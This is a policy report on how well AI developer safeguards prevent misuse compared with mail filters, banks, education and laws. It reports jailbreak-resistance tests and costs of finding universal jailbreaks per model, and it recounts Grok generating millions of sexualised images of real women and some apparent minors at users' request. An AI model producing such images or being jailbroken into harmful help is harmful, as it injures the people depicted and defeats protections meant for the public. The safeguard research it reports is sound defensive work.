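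AISI has tried harder to get past safeguards than SecureBio, which did not spend months disguising its requests. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past a system's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests, and they have found one for every system they have tested. But finding one has become harder where companies have invested in layered defences. AISI compared two systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to get past the second's. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It also cautions that answers obtained this way may be wrong, or useless to a beginner.

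The American research group FAR.AI estimated in dollars how much companies' models differed in their resistance to attack (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking.

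| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields; $24 for hacking alone |

These figures assume an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's own tools. An expert would find more ways in. Some models resist attack less well than others mainly because their developers have put less effort into protecting them. Every weakness that FAR.AI found belonged to a known type that some other company was already defending against. In one of AISI's competitions, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack.

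Even developers with strong safeguards do not protect every subject equally. AISI usually finds safeguards much easier to bypass on subjects other than biology, and models answer some harmful requests without a jailbreak. A developer that advertises seven hours of resistance to misuse for biological weapons may have almost no resistance to misuse for fraud.

### Account monitoring and bans

A filter checks one request at a time, but the company can review everything an account has done. Twenty questions that each seem innocent may together describe a crime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can make a model safe against misuse, but they are more hopeful about reviewing accounts. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, they point out that investigators may have hundreds of requests to examine and more time to examine them. If an attack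 has already happened, investigators can also use it as evidence of what the user intended. The risk of losing an account or being prosecuted may also deter some people from misuse.

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, recounts that the company blocked them, though no law required it to monitor for such use. These cases show that monitoring catches some worrying users, but nobody can calculate a detection rate without an estimate of how many others went unnoticed.

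Narayanan and Kapoor also complained that companies across the industry disclose too little to show how well monitoring works. Open release removes monitoring more completely than it removes any other safeguard because, as AISI notes, people can then run copies of the model on private machines, where no one can monitor them.

### Limits on product features

The developer can also withdraw a feature from everyone instead of guessing at each user's purpose. A company that will not produce nude images of anybody does not need to work out who is lying about consent. Or the company can require proof that a liar will struggle to provide. Some voice-cloning services, for example, make the person whose voice is being cloned read a script live.

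These limits are hard for users to talk their way past, but they also block legitimate uses. A ban on nude images stops artists too, and requiring the speaker to read a script live stops a man from cloning his dead father's voice to hear it again. The limits are part of the service, not the model, so they disappear if the developer publishes the weights. They also don't affect rival products that still have the feature.

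### What the request leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that whether a request is misuse often depends on facts the request does not contain. This would be true even if nobody could jailbreak a model. A phishing email may remind its recipient of a deadline and ask her to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the fraudster doesn't need to show the model, so a model could not refuse to write every phishing email without also refusing to write honest ones.

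The same reasoning applies to disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts on social media did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false ones. A propagandist could ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and add a misleading slant himself.

For *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, Reuters journalists had chatbots write several dozen phishing emails and sent the nine most promising to older people, many of whom clicked. Because the journalists picked the best emails, as criminals presumably would, the result does not measure how often an ordinary phishing message succeeds. Still, the test shows that the chatbots' refusals did not prevent the journalists from getting persuasive emails.

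A developer could try to give the model more context for judging intent, but to judge it well, the model would need extensive access to the user's personal information. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that this would make systems less secure because it breaks the rule that software should have no more access than its task requires. A fraudster could also feed the model a false history.

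Cullen O'Keefe replied to them in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He accepts that many safeguards belong outside the model but objects to a blanket rule, because some make sense at the model level. He is right that the best place for a safeguard varies, and it depends largely on the kind of harm.

The objection is strong for persuasive text. A romance scam uses the same words as a love letter, so a control that blocked most of the scams would also block many love letters. The control may also have less harm to prevent than people assume. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), AISI researchers used a series of prompts to ask models for help with romance scams, impersonating chief executives and identity theft. They tested 14 models in about 20,000 evaluations and found that text-based AI gave little practical help with fraud,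 according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026). If a criminal can write the email almost as well without the model, even a perfect refusal prevents little fraud. However, the tests date from February 2026 or earlier, and models have improved quickly since. "Uncensored" open-weight models also posed a higher risk than closed models with safeguards, so the safeguards had some value.

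The objection is much weaker for sexual images. An AI-made image of child sexual abuse is harmful whatever the user's purpose, and Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for it. They first made the same exception for intimate images of adults who had not consented, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person pictured consented. The correction is logically sound but changes little in practice, because they still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nudes. Most people don't need AI-generated nudes, but a chatbot that refused to write emails would be of little use.

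Voice cloning falls between these two cases. A filter that checks the script of a fake kidnapping call fails for the reason Narayanan and Kapoor give, but checking that the person whose voice is being cloned has consented does not depend on the script.

Dangerous biology is also an intermediate case. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of an attacker's questions would be about general laboratory work, and that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping. AISI's experience is more encouraging, since safeguards have improved most in biology. It suggests this is partly because companies can more easily restrict a subject that has few innocent uses. A developer can therefore tightly restrict the most dangerous topics and still answer routine questions about growing cells, but an attacker who needs only the routine answers will get them.

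### Mail filters, platforms and banks

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to operate where attackers use the AI's output. A mail filter can examine the link and attachment that a fraudster hid from the model, and compare the message with thousands of others. A social media platform can notice that 300 accounts opened on the same day are all posting the same story. A bank can see that a customer is about to send her savings to an account opened last week.

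These defences are structural measures, but companies other than the AI developer run them. Narayanan and Kapoor show that a model cannot recognise a phishing email, which is a reason to improve mail filters but not to expect more from teaching people to recognise one. The trial at UC San Diego Health suggests that such teaching helps little.

They later made a broader case for such defences in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that restricting AI models relies on a single chokepoint, which one technical advance could bypass, while resilience spreads defences across society. Their precedent is computer security. When worms began to spread through the early internet, defenders improved browsers and operating systems and paid people to report flaws, rather than restricting access to computers. *The missing quadrant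 in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks.

The precedent is only partly reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers had the upper hand for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and they expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk now. They say governments have underinvested in resilience because it requires many agencies and companies to act together, while restricting AI companies takes only one decision.

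Direct evidence on how well these defences work against AI misuse is uneven. Narayanan and Kapoor call mail filters and lists of dangerous web addresses the best defences against phishing, but they give no measurements. The screening of DNA orders, which they also recommend, has been tested better. AI can redesign a dangerous protein so that screening software is less likely to recognise it. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening programs after their makers had patched them against this. Two reliably detected fragments only 50 nucleotides (DNA letters) long, which is better than the standard in American guidelines, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. Horvitz still thinks the field urgently needs other methods as AI design advances.

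DNA screening works no matter which model the customer used, even an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. But not every company screens, and a customer can look for one that doesn't.

UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reported in its *Annual Fraud Report 2025* that the industry prevented £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, about two-thirds of what criminals attempted. Fraud is "unauthorised" when the customer did not approve the payment, as when a thief uses stolen card details. The figures come from the banks themselves and do not separate fraud that used AI from other fraud. They also provide little evidence about voice-clone scams, in which the customer makes the payment and may insist on it when the bank asks. Deborah Del Mastro wired her money from several locations, so no single clerk would have seen the whole pattern, but a computer that linked the transfers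 might have detected it.

Mail filters and banks can do even less about a sexual deepfake, because there is no payment to stop and the image may travel by private message. A platform can remove copies, but by then classmates have seen it. The weakness of these alternative defences is another reason the context objection carries less weight for images.

Developer controls can give other defences time to improve. AISI calls this time an "adaptation buffer", the gap between when defenders learn of a new capability and when criminals can use it cheaply. In 2026 AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. A software company can patch a serious flaw it knows about in a few months, but a school district can hardly replace its computers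 in that time.

### Deceiving a person and deceiving a safeguard

Lies can fool both people and safeguards. Teaching one person to distrust cloned voices doesn't make his neighbour safer, but when a developer repairs a control, everyone the flaw might have harmed benefits at once. SecureBio reported the weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra to OpenAI on 30 October 2026 and received updated versions on 6 November, 11 days before the public release. No course could reach every potential scam target in a week, and the people it did reach would start to forget what they had learned.

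Applying the same safeguard to every user makes its failures worse. A scammer who fools one mother learns something about how to fool other mothers, but still has to deceive each one separately. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can use it repeatedly and share it with others.

Suppose scammers make 1,000 attempts a month and people resist 90% of them, independently of one another. There will be about 100 victims a month, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. Now suppose a safeguard instead stops every attempt in nine months out of ten and none in the tenth, because someone has found a flaw that the developer has not yet repaired. The average is still 100 victims a month, but the bad month has 1,000. The average is a fair way to compare the two defenses against household fraud, where losses add up, but the bad month matters far more when the threat is a weapon that could kill thousands.

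Attackers can also make repeated attempts to get past a safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, succeeded about half of the time. If the attempts were independent, each would have had about a 6.7% chance of success (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5), so a safeguard that stops about 93% of single attempts would still let through about half of the attackers who try ten times. The report gives this success rate alongside results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, so it is only a rough guide to how often users who disguise their own requests would succeed.

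A company running a hosted service has one advantage over a person, because it can count a user's attempts. Del Mastro had no way of knowing how many other families the same man had called that week. A developer that monitors its accounts can see when one has tried 40 versions of the same forbidden request, and close that account.

When developers control safeguards centrally, protection can also change without anyone outside the company noticing. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes how the group behind the Astra test now regularly sends models the same 542 biology questions. Most models' results stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. That change removed many false refusals, but a company could loosen the controls on harmful requests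 just as quickly, so a safeguard's score at release is weak evidence of how it will perform a year later.

AISI notes that nobody can patch a weakness in copies of an open-weight model that other people are already running. The developer can publish a safer version, but a criminal has no reason to install it.

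## Whether restricting a tool reduces abuse or moves it elsewhere

Someone refused by one AI product can try another. If everyone did, developer controls would prevent no abuse, however well each one worked. Few studies have measured how many people switch. But in the winter of 2025–26, the social network X made one kind of abuse very easy and then, about two weeks later, much harder. This was a natural experiment because X made the changes for reasons unrelated to research, and researchers could compare what people did before and after.

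### What changed when X restricted Grok

Elon Musk's AI company xAI owns X and makes Grok, a chatbot with a public account there. A user can reply to somebody else's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result in the same thread. In late December 2025 Musk announced a one-click picture-editing feature, and on 31 December he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

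The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period, and an AI tool classed 65% of the sample as sexualised. The definition was broad and included any photorealistic person in swimwear. The researchers did not have the users' requests or the original photographs, so they could not tell how many people had consented. Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women and put the share at 41% or more, which is at least 1.8 million images.

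Around 9 January, X then limited image generation to paying subscribers, and about five days later it announced that Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. The European non-profit AI Forensics, in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that 53% of the images it sampled between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%.

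The abuse did not stop altogether. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and examined 50,041 in which it had made an image. A language model flagged likely cases of abuse, and a person checked each one. In 1,526 of the 50,041 conversations (3.05%), Grok supplied a sexualised image of a real person at a user's request. The figure falls to 2.94% without the 57 conversations in which users said they were the person in the picture.

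| Source | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Photorealistic people in sexual situations, underwear, swimwear or similar | 65% of images |
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | People in minimal attire | Below 10% of images |
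| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | About 3% of conversations with an image |

The 65% and 3% figures are not comparable, because the first includes ordinary pictures of people in swimwear, while the second includes only pictures that somebody explicitly asked Grok to sexualise. The two AI Forensics figures are the closest to a like-for-like comparison, and between them the share of images with people in minimal attire fell by at least 81%. The total number of images also fell after X introduced the subscriber limit. If it halved, for example, the number showing people in minimal attire would have fallen by more than 90%.

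X had no comparison group, so the restrictions may not explain the whole decline. The craze might have faded anyway, and governments had begun to investigate. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before the subscriber limit and almost all of them afterwards. If those users had carried on as before and nobody else had subscribed, the limit alone would have cut the number of images by 78%. But there is direct evidence that the second restriction had some effect too. Conger and colleagues found that Grok began to ignore most requests to put women in bikinis, although it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

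In the later data, banning each user after their first case in the sample would also have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%. The other 55% were first cases, which only a control that works before the image exists can stop. The cases came from 839 users. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20%. The benefit of bans could be larger than 45%, since Fontana and colleagues saw only a sample of each user's conversations, or smaller if banned users opened new accounts.

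### What the targets could have done

Educating the people in the photographs could hardly have prevented this, because a user who wanted to undress a woman on X needed only a photograph that she or someone else had already posted. In the December sample, AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts.

Short of taking down all her photographs, a target could do little except report the image afterwards. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, writes that many victims told Fortune that X had not answered their reports and that the images stayed up. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit of X in which reports of non-consensual sexual images led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints about such images got them removed quickly. A course could usefully teach people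 to file copyright complaints, but others would have seen the image before the complaint was made, and somebody else may own the rights to the original photograph.

### Where the blocked users could go

The January restrictions covered Grok's account on X, but people could still generate sexual images in private on the same company's separate Grok app and website. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, according to Desmarais's *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. The website did not always comply, since Grok refused when Desmarais's outlet, Euronews, asked it for a sexual image the next day. In June, Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and people were openly sharing guides to getting round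 the restrictions, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

AI Forensics points to a legal reason for the gap. The European Union's Digital Services Act covers X because it is a very large platform, but did not cover Grok's own website and apps. Pressure from European regulators therefore gave the company more reason to fix the public account than the private tool.

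None of this shows how many people moved from X to the website. The images there were more explicit, with full nudity and sex acts, but a user had to take another step to show them to the target and her friends. Someone who switched from the public account to the private tool could therefore make a more explicit image and still do less harm, if he kept it to himself.

Users could also go to nudification sites, which turn photographs of clothed people into nude images. These sites appear to produce far fewer images than Grok did. Over 24 hours in early January, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour posted by Grok, as Bloomberg reported in *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour, according to Nolan. If that is the average for each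 site, the five together made about 395 an hour, and Grok made about 17 times as many.

But the figure of 79 probably leaves out most of the images people make in private. Ten leading nudification sites together received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. That is over 13,000 visits an hour, before the surge in Grok images began. If half of those visits produced one image each, the sites were making about as many images an hour as Grok did at its peak. Oh's comparison is therefore better evidence of how many more sexual images Grok made public than of how many more it created.

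Traffic to such sites has since grown. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that the ten most visited received more than 38 million visits in October 2026. Some of the increase may have come from people whom X had blocked, from people who first learned from the Grok scandal that such pictures were easy to make, or from better and cheaper tools. The two lists of sites may also differ. Weekly traffic for the same sites through January 2026 would be much better evidence, because visits would have jumped in mid-January if many users had left X for them.

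### The EU ban and the open-weight supply

The European Union has tried to restrict the whole category of tool. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. On the morning the ban took effect, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites still opened in Germany and Italy. EU users had made 6.3 million visits to the ten sites in October.

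The sites' main concession to the law appeared to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a nonexistent woman. None rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The tests took place on the first day of the ban, before regulators had time to act, so it is too early to say that the ban has failed. But the law did not make most of the big sites close in advance.

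Operators can replace a closed site fairly cheaply because they don't have to build an image model. At least two of the sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded.

People can also find such models without going to a nudification site. Hugging Face, the main public library of open AI models, hosts "Spaces", small cloud apps that people can use in a browser. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics gave nine of Hugging Face's leading image-editing models an AI-made picture of a woman and asked for the same pose and face, "but topless", and seven complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

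AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces to see what people asked for. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual. Among those, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise somebody, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output. Users therefore still have plenty of alternatives when Google's and OpenAI's strong safeguards block their requests.

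Someone with no technical knowledge can look for another tool in an app store. In *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project set up accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy and found 135 apps that could undress people in photographs or put them in sexual videos. Both stores blocked searches for "nudify" and "undress", and the researchers then tried phrases such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor". The apps had 5.5 billion downloads in total, but that figure includes everyone who installed a general photo editor, so it is a poor measure of how many people used the apps to undress somebody.

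These alternatives still depend on companies that could restrict them. Mantzarlis found nudification sites using services from Google and from Cloudflare, which helps websites stay online. Apple tightened its rules three days after the Tech Transparency Project contacted it. AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether Hugging Face Spaces can digitally undress people, so Hugging Face could look for these tools without waiting for complaints. But the apps that Apple and Google had removed from their stores kept working on the test phones, so removing an app does not stop people who already have it from using it.

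### A new law, a closed website and three busier forums

The most careful study of where this activity goes looks at sharing the images rather than making them. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for such images, closed after a company it relied on withdrew its service. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) treated the two events as one shock and measured activity on three other forums.

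To estimate what would have happened without the shock, they built a "synthetic control" for the deepfake section of each forum. This was a weighted combination of sections devoted to other kinds of pornography, chosen to follow activity in the deepfake section as closely as possible before 28 April. They then compared the two over the next 23 weeks. Activity in the deepfake section rose above the control in several places, whereas it should have fallen below the control if the law and the closure had deterred people.

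| Forum | Average weekly difference from the synthetic control |
|---|---|
| Website A, deepfake section | 737 more posts, 111 more new contributors |
| Website B, images tagged as AI-generated | 103 more posts, 11 more new contributors |
| 4chan, board for adult requests | 3,294 more posts |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan, 86% were requests for sexual fakes, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, classmates and colleagues. Two other categories on Website B, for fakes and celebrities, did not change significantly.

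This is good evidence that the shock did not suppress activity on the three forums, but weaker evidence that users moved there from MrDeepfakes. The increase on Website A began in March, before either event, and a British online safety deadline that month may have affected the site. 4chan was also offline for 11 days in April. The 4chan comparison included only ten boards, so chance alone would make the requests board the most extreme about one time in ten.

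The increase also seems too large to be explained only by activity moving from MrDeepfakes. An earlier count found 48,734 posts there, or about 134 a week over its seven years, which is less than a fifth of the extra posts on Website A alone. MrDeepfakes may have been much busier towards the end, but some of the growth was probably new activity. Without a count of posts across all such sites, nobody can say whether the total would have been even higher if MrDeepfakes had stayed open.

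The law was also barely in force, because platforms did not have to remove images on request until 19 May 2026, months after the study ended. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign of removals on the three forums. The law did not restrict the tools either. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that members of forums for making these images knew the law applied only to platforms and people who share images. Members who taught others to make them, advertised tools or requested pictures carried on. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's results therefore suggest that abuse may continue when penalties are announced but not enforced, or when one site closes and others remain. They do not show that blocking the edits on X was useless.

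### Attackers with open models and resold accounts

Computer criminals have even better alternatives. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which AI agents search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Security professionals had designed these programs to test their clients' defences. Attackers ran them on cheap open models or on models they bought access to from illegal resellers.

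Each alternative to a restricted tool avoids a different control. An attacker who uses an open model has no account for a developer to close. A reseller provides access to a hosted model through accounts that someone else opened, so the company's identity checks don't reach the attacker, who only has to buy another login after a ban. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets also sell jailbroken and custom models.

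The agency did not say how many of these attackers had first tried a mainstream product and been refused. Some may have chosen open models because they were cheaper. Either way, a stronger refusal in one company's chatbot would not have stopped them. The agency also said the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Closing a forgotten entry point protects an organisation whichever model the attacker uses.

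### Coal gas and OxyContin

Public health has two well-documented cases in which a product became much harder to use for a harmful purpose, with opposite results.

In the early 1960s, the gas supplied to British homes contained enough carbon monoxide to be lethal. It accounted for more than 40% of the 5,714 suicides in England and Wales in 1963. Suppliers then changed how they made the gas, and later replaced it with natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. By 1975, suicides using domestic gas had almost disappeared, and the annual number of suicides by any method had fallen by 35%, to 3,693. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew set out these figures in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988).

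The figures also give a rough measure of displacement. Suicides involving domestic gas fell by about 2,300 a year, while all other suicides rose by about 300. If all of those additional people would otherwise have used gas, displacement was about 13%. Better medical care may have contributed to the fall in total suicides, but it should also have reduced deaths by other means, which rose slightly. Over the same years, suicide was increasing in most other European countries.

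OxyContin is a slow-release opioid painkiller. People who misused it often crushed the tablets to get the full dose at once, so in August 2010 the manufacturer replaced them with tablets that were hard to crush. In a 2012 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Cicero, Ellis and Surratt reported on 2,566 Americans entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% before the change to 12.8% less than two years later. The new tablet was a success if judged only by misuse of OxyContin.

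The researchers also interviewed 103 of the patients in more depth. About a quarter had found a way to tamper with the new tablet, and two-thirds had switched to another opioid, most often heroin. American deaths involving heroin rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to about 10,600 in 2014. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that these deaths began to climb the month after the new tablet appeared, and climbed faster in places where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. They estimated that one heroin death replaced each opioid death the reformulation prevented.

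Heroin was becoming more available in those years for other reasons, so the new tablet may not explain the whole rise. The tablet may also have kept some people from starting to misuse OxyContin, a benefit that would take longer to affect the number of deaths. But it did not produce the early fall in total deaths that its designers must have hoped for.

### What makes displacement likely

Displacement is a share of harm, so it depends both on how many people switch and on how much damage they do afterwards:

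displacement = share of blocked harm whose authors switch × harm of the substitute relative to the original

If two-thirds of the people misusing a tool switch to a substitute that does one and a half times as much harm, displacement is 100% (0.67 × 1.5 ≈ 1) and the restriction doesn't reduce total harm. If half of them switch to something half as harmful, displacement is 25%. If displacement exceeds 100%, the restriction increases total harm.

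People are more likely to switch to a substitute if they are determined. Dependence on opioids lasts for years, and withdrawal gives a person a strong reason to find another drug that day. A suicidal crisis often passes, and someone who survives it may never try again. An extortion gang that misuses AI has a lasting motive to find a substitute, because it loses income every day it lacks a working tool. Many of the people who asked Grok to undress a stranger probably acted on a passing impulse. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, 669 of the 839 users had only one recorded case, though they may have had others that the researchers did not collect.

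A user's determination matters more when the substitute takes effort. Fontana and colleagues say that publishing a sexual fake used to take four steps: finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere. Grok merged these into a single public reply, and restricting Grok restores the other three steps. If half of users gave up at each extra step, only one in eight would finish (0.5³). If a tenth gave up at each, 73% would finish. This kind of dropout protects people here, though it also makes leaflets about folic acid ineffective.

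The 14-fold jump in Grok's output suggests that many people make such images only when it takes almost no effort. Anyone determined to make sexual fakes could already have used a nudification site in November. This evidence is limited, because the jump includes harmless pictures and millions of people learned about the feature from Musk's posts. People who have seen what AI can do may also be more willing to look for another tool than they were before.

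The British gas change left no easy substitute of the same kind because suppliers replaced the gas in every home, whereas the new OxyContin tablet changed one product in a country with many other opioids. Most restrictions on AI tools so far look more like the OxyContin change. X restricted one account while its owner's website stayed more permissive, and Google and OpenAI refuse requests that a model on Hugging Face will fulfil. The EU ban is meant to cover the whole supply, so its enforcement over the next year matters more than any single chatbot's refusal rate. But the ban can't remove models people have already downloaded, so the most determined users will keep an alternative.

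A substitute can also be worse in ways that a count of images or attacks does not capture. Heroin varies in strength, unknown to the user, so people who switched to it took a greater risk with each dose. An attacker who moves from a hosted model to an open one may get a slightly weaker tool, but the hosted model's developer can no longer see the attack, warn its victims or give the police records. Restriction may therefore stop amateurs but make professional attackers harder to detect. It often works out better for sexual images. A nudification site can make a more explicit picture than Grok did on X, but it does not post the picture under the woman's own photograph, where her followers will see it.

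## What each approach costs for the harm it prevents

A restriction that many offenders get round can still be a good buy if it costs little. Economists judge this with the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which divides the extra cost of one measure over another by the extra harm it prevents:

cost per extra incident prevented = (cost of A − cost of B) ÷ (incidents A prevents − incidents B prevents)

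If measure B is doing nothing, the consent check in the earlier example cost $10,000 for each voice-clone fraud it stopped, and the leaflet cost $2,000. A government that chose the check over the leaflet would pay $2.9 million more to stop 250 more frauds, or $11,600 for each extra one. Whether that is worth paying depends on the value of stopping a fraud. If each fraud cost its victim $5,400, as Deborah Del Mastro's did, the leaflet would save more money than it cost and the check would not. But that figure leaves out the harm of the five hours she spent believing that a cartel had her daughter.

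### Whose costs count

When a state requires a consent check, it pays only for enforcement, while the developer pays to build the check and honest customers spend time completing it. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, point out that developers typically pass such costs on to consumers, whereas the cost of a harm that nobody prevented falls first on the victim. If the state issues a leaflet instead, it pays for the printing and the public spends time reading it. A study will therefore favour the check if it counts only government spending, and the leaflet if it counts only the developer's spending.

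Advocates of education often leave the public's time out of its cost. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, valued that time at $14.50 an hour, twice the American minimum wage. If each of 180 million internet users spends an hour a year following a piece of security advice, the advice costs $2.6 billion a year and has to prevent at least that much loss to be worthwhile. Herley also considered a hypothetical attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. Advice that takes every user more than about one second a day would waste more time than the attack. He concluded that people who ignore most security advice are behaving rationally.

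Under one legal principle, when several parties could have prevented a harm, whoever could have done so most cheaply is held responsible. Curl and Rozenshtein call this principle useful but contested. If somebody relies on false medical information from an AI system, the developer, the company that built the app, the platform that spread the text and the reader could each have prevented the harm, and people will disagree about whose cost was lowest. With deliberate misuse, the misuser may be responsible under this principle, since he only has to stop, but courts often cannot reach him.

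### Salt limits against dietary advice

Health economists have compared the two approaches directly for salt. *Cost-effectiveness of interventions to reduce dietary salt intake* (Cobiac, Vos and Veerman, 2010) modelled heart disease and stroke over the remaining lifetimes of people living in Australia in 2003. The study compared the country's existing voluntary scheme for food manufacturers, legal limits on salt in processed food, and dietary advice for either everyone at increased risk or only those at high risk. It measured the benefit in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted, where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.

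The voluntary scheme and the legal limits both saved money under every set of assumptions, because the treatment they prevented would have cost more than the measures did. Dietary advice cost A$100,000 per DALY averted at best, with a range of A$64,000 to A$180,000, which is above the A$50,000 threshold that Australian evaluators commonly use for good value. Legal limits could bring 20 times the health benefit of the voluntary scheme.

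The model's accounting favoured the salt limits. It included patients' time and travel but not what manufacturers would spend on making food with less salt, according to Hope, Webster and colleagues' *A systematic review of economic evaluations of population-based sodium reduction interventions* (2017). An editorial published with the study, Cappuccio and Capewell's *How to cut down salt intake in populations* (2010), mentions industry costs among those counted, but these seem to have been the costs of running the voluntary scheme.

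The omission probably did not change the ranking. In the model in *The health gains and cost savings of dietary salt reduction interventions*, the legal limits saved A$3.3 billion and averted 110,000 DALYs. Manufacturers would have to spend more than A$3.3 billion before the limits stopped saving money, and about A$14.3 billion before they became as poor value as the advice (A$3.3 billion + 110,000 DALYs × A$100,000 per DALY).

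In some poorer countries, education was more cost-effective. Hope and colleagues describe a Vietnamese evaluation of 12 measures against heart disease, in which a mass-media campaign about salt was the most cost-effective, at $118 per DALY. In a Syrian evaluation, health promotion saved money, while compulsory reformulation on its own cost about $5,450 for each year of life gained. One likely reason is that people in such countries add most of their salt at home, as *Sodium Consumption* explains. The same article puts the cost of largely educational programmes there at less than $0.40 per person a year. Another reason is that the Syrian researchers included manufacturers' estimates of what reformulation would cost.

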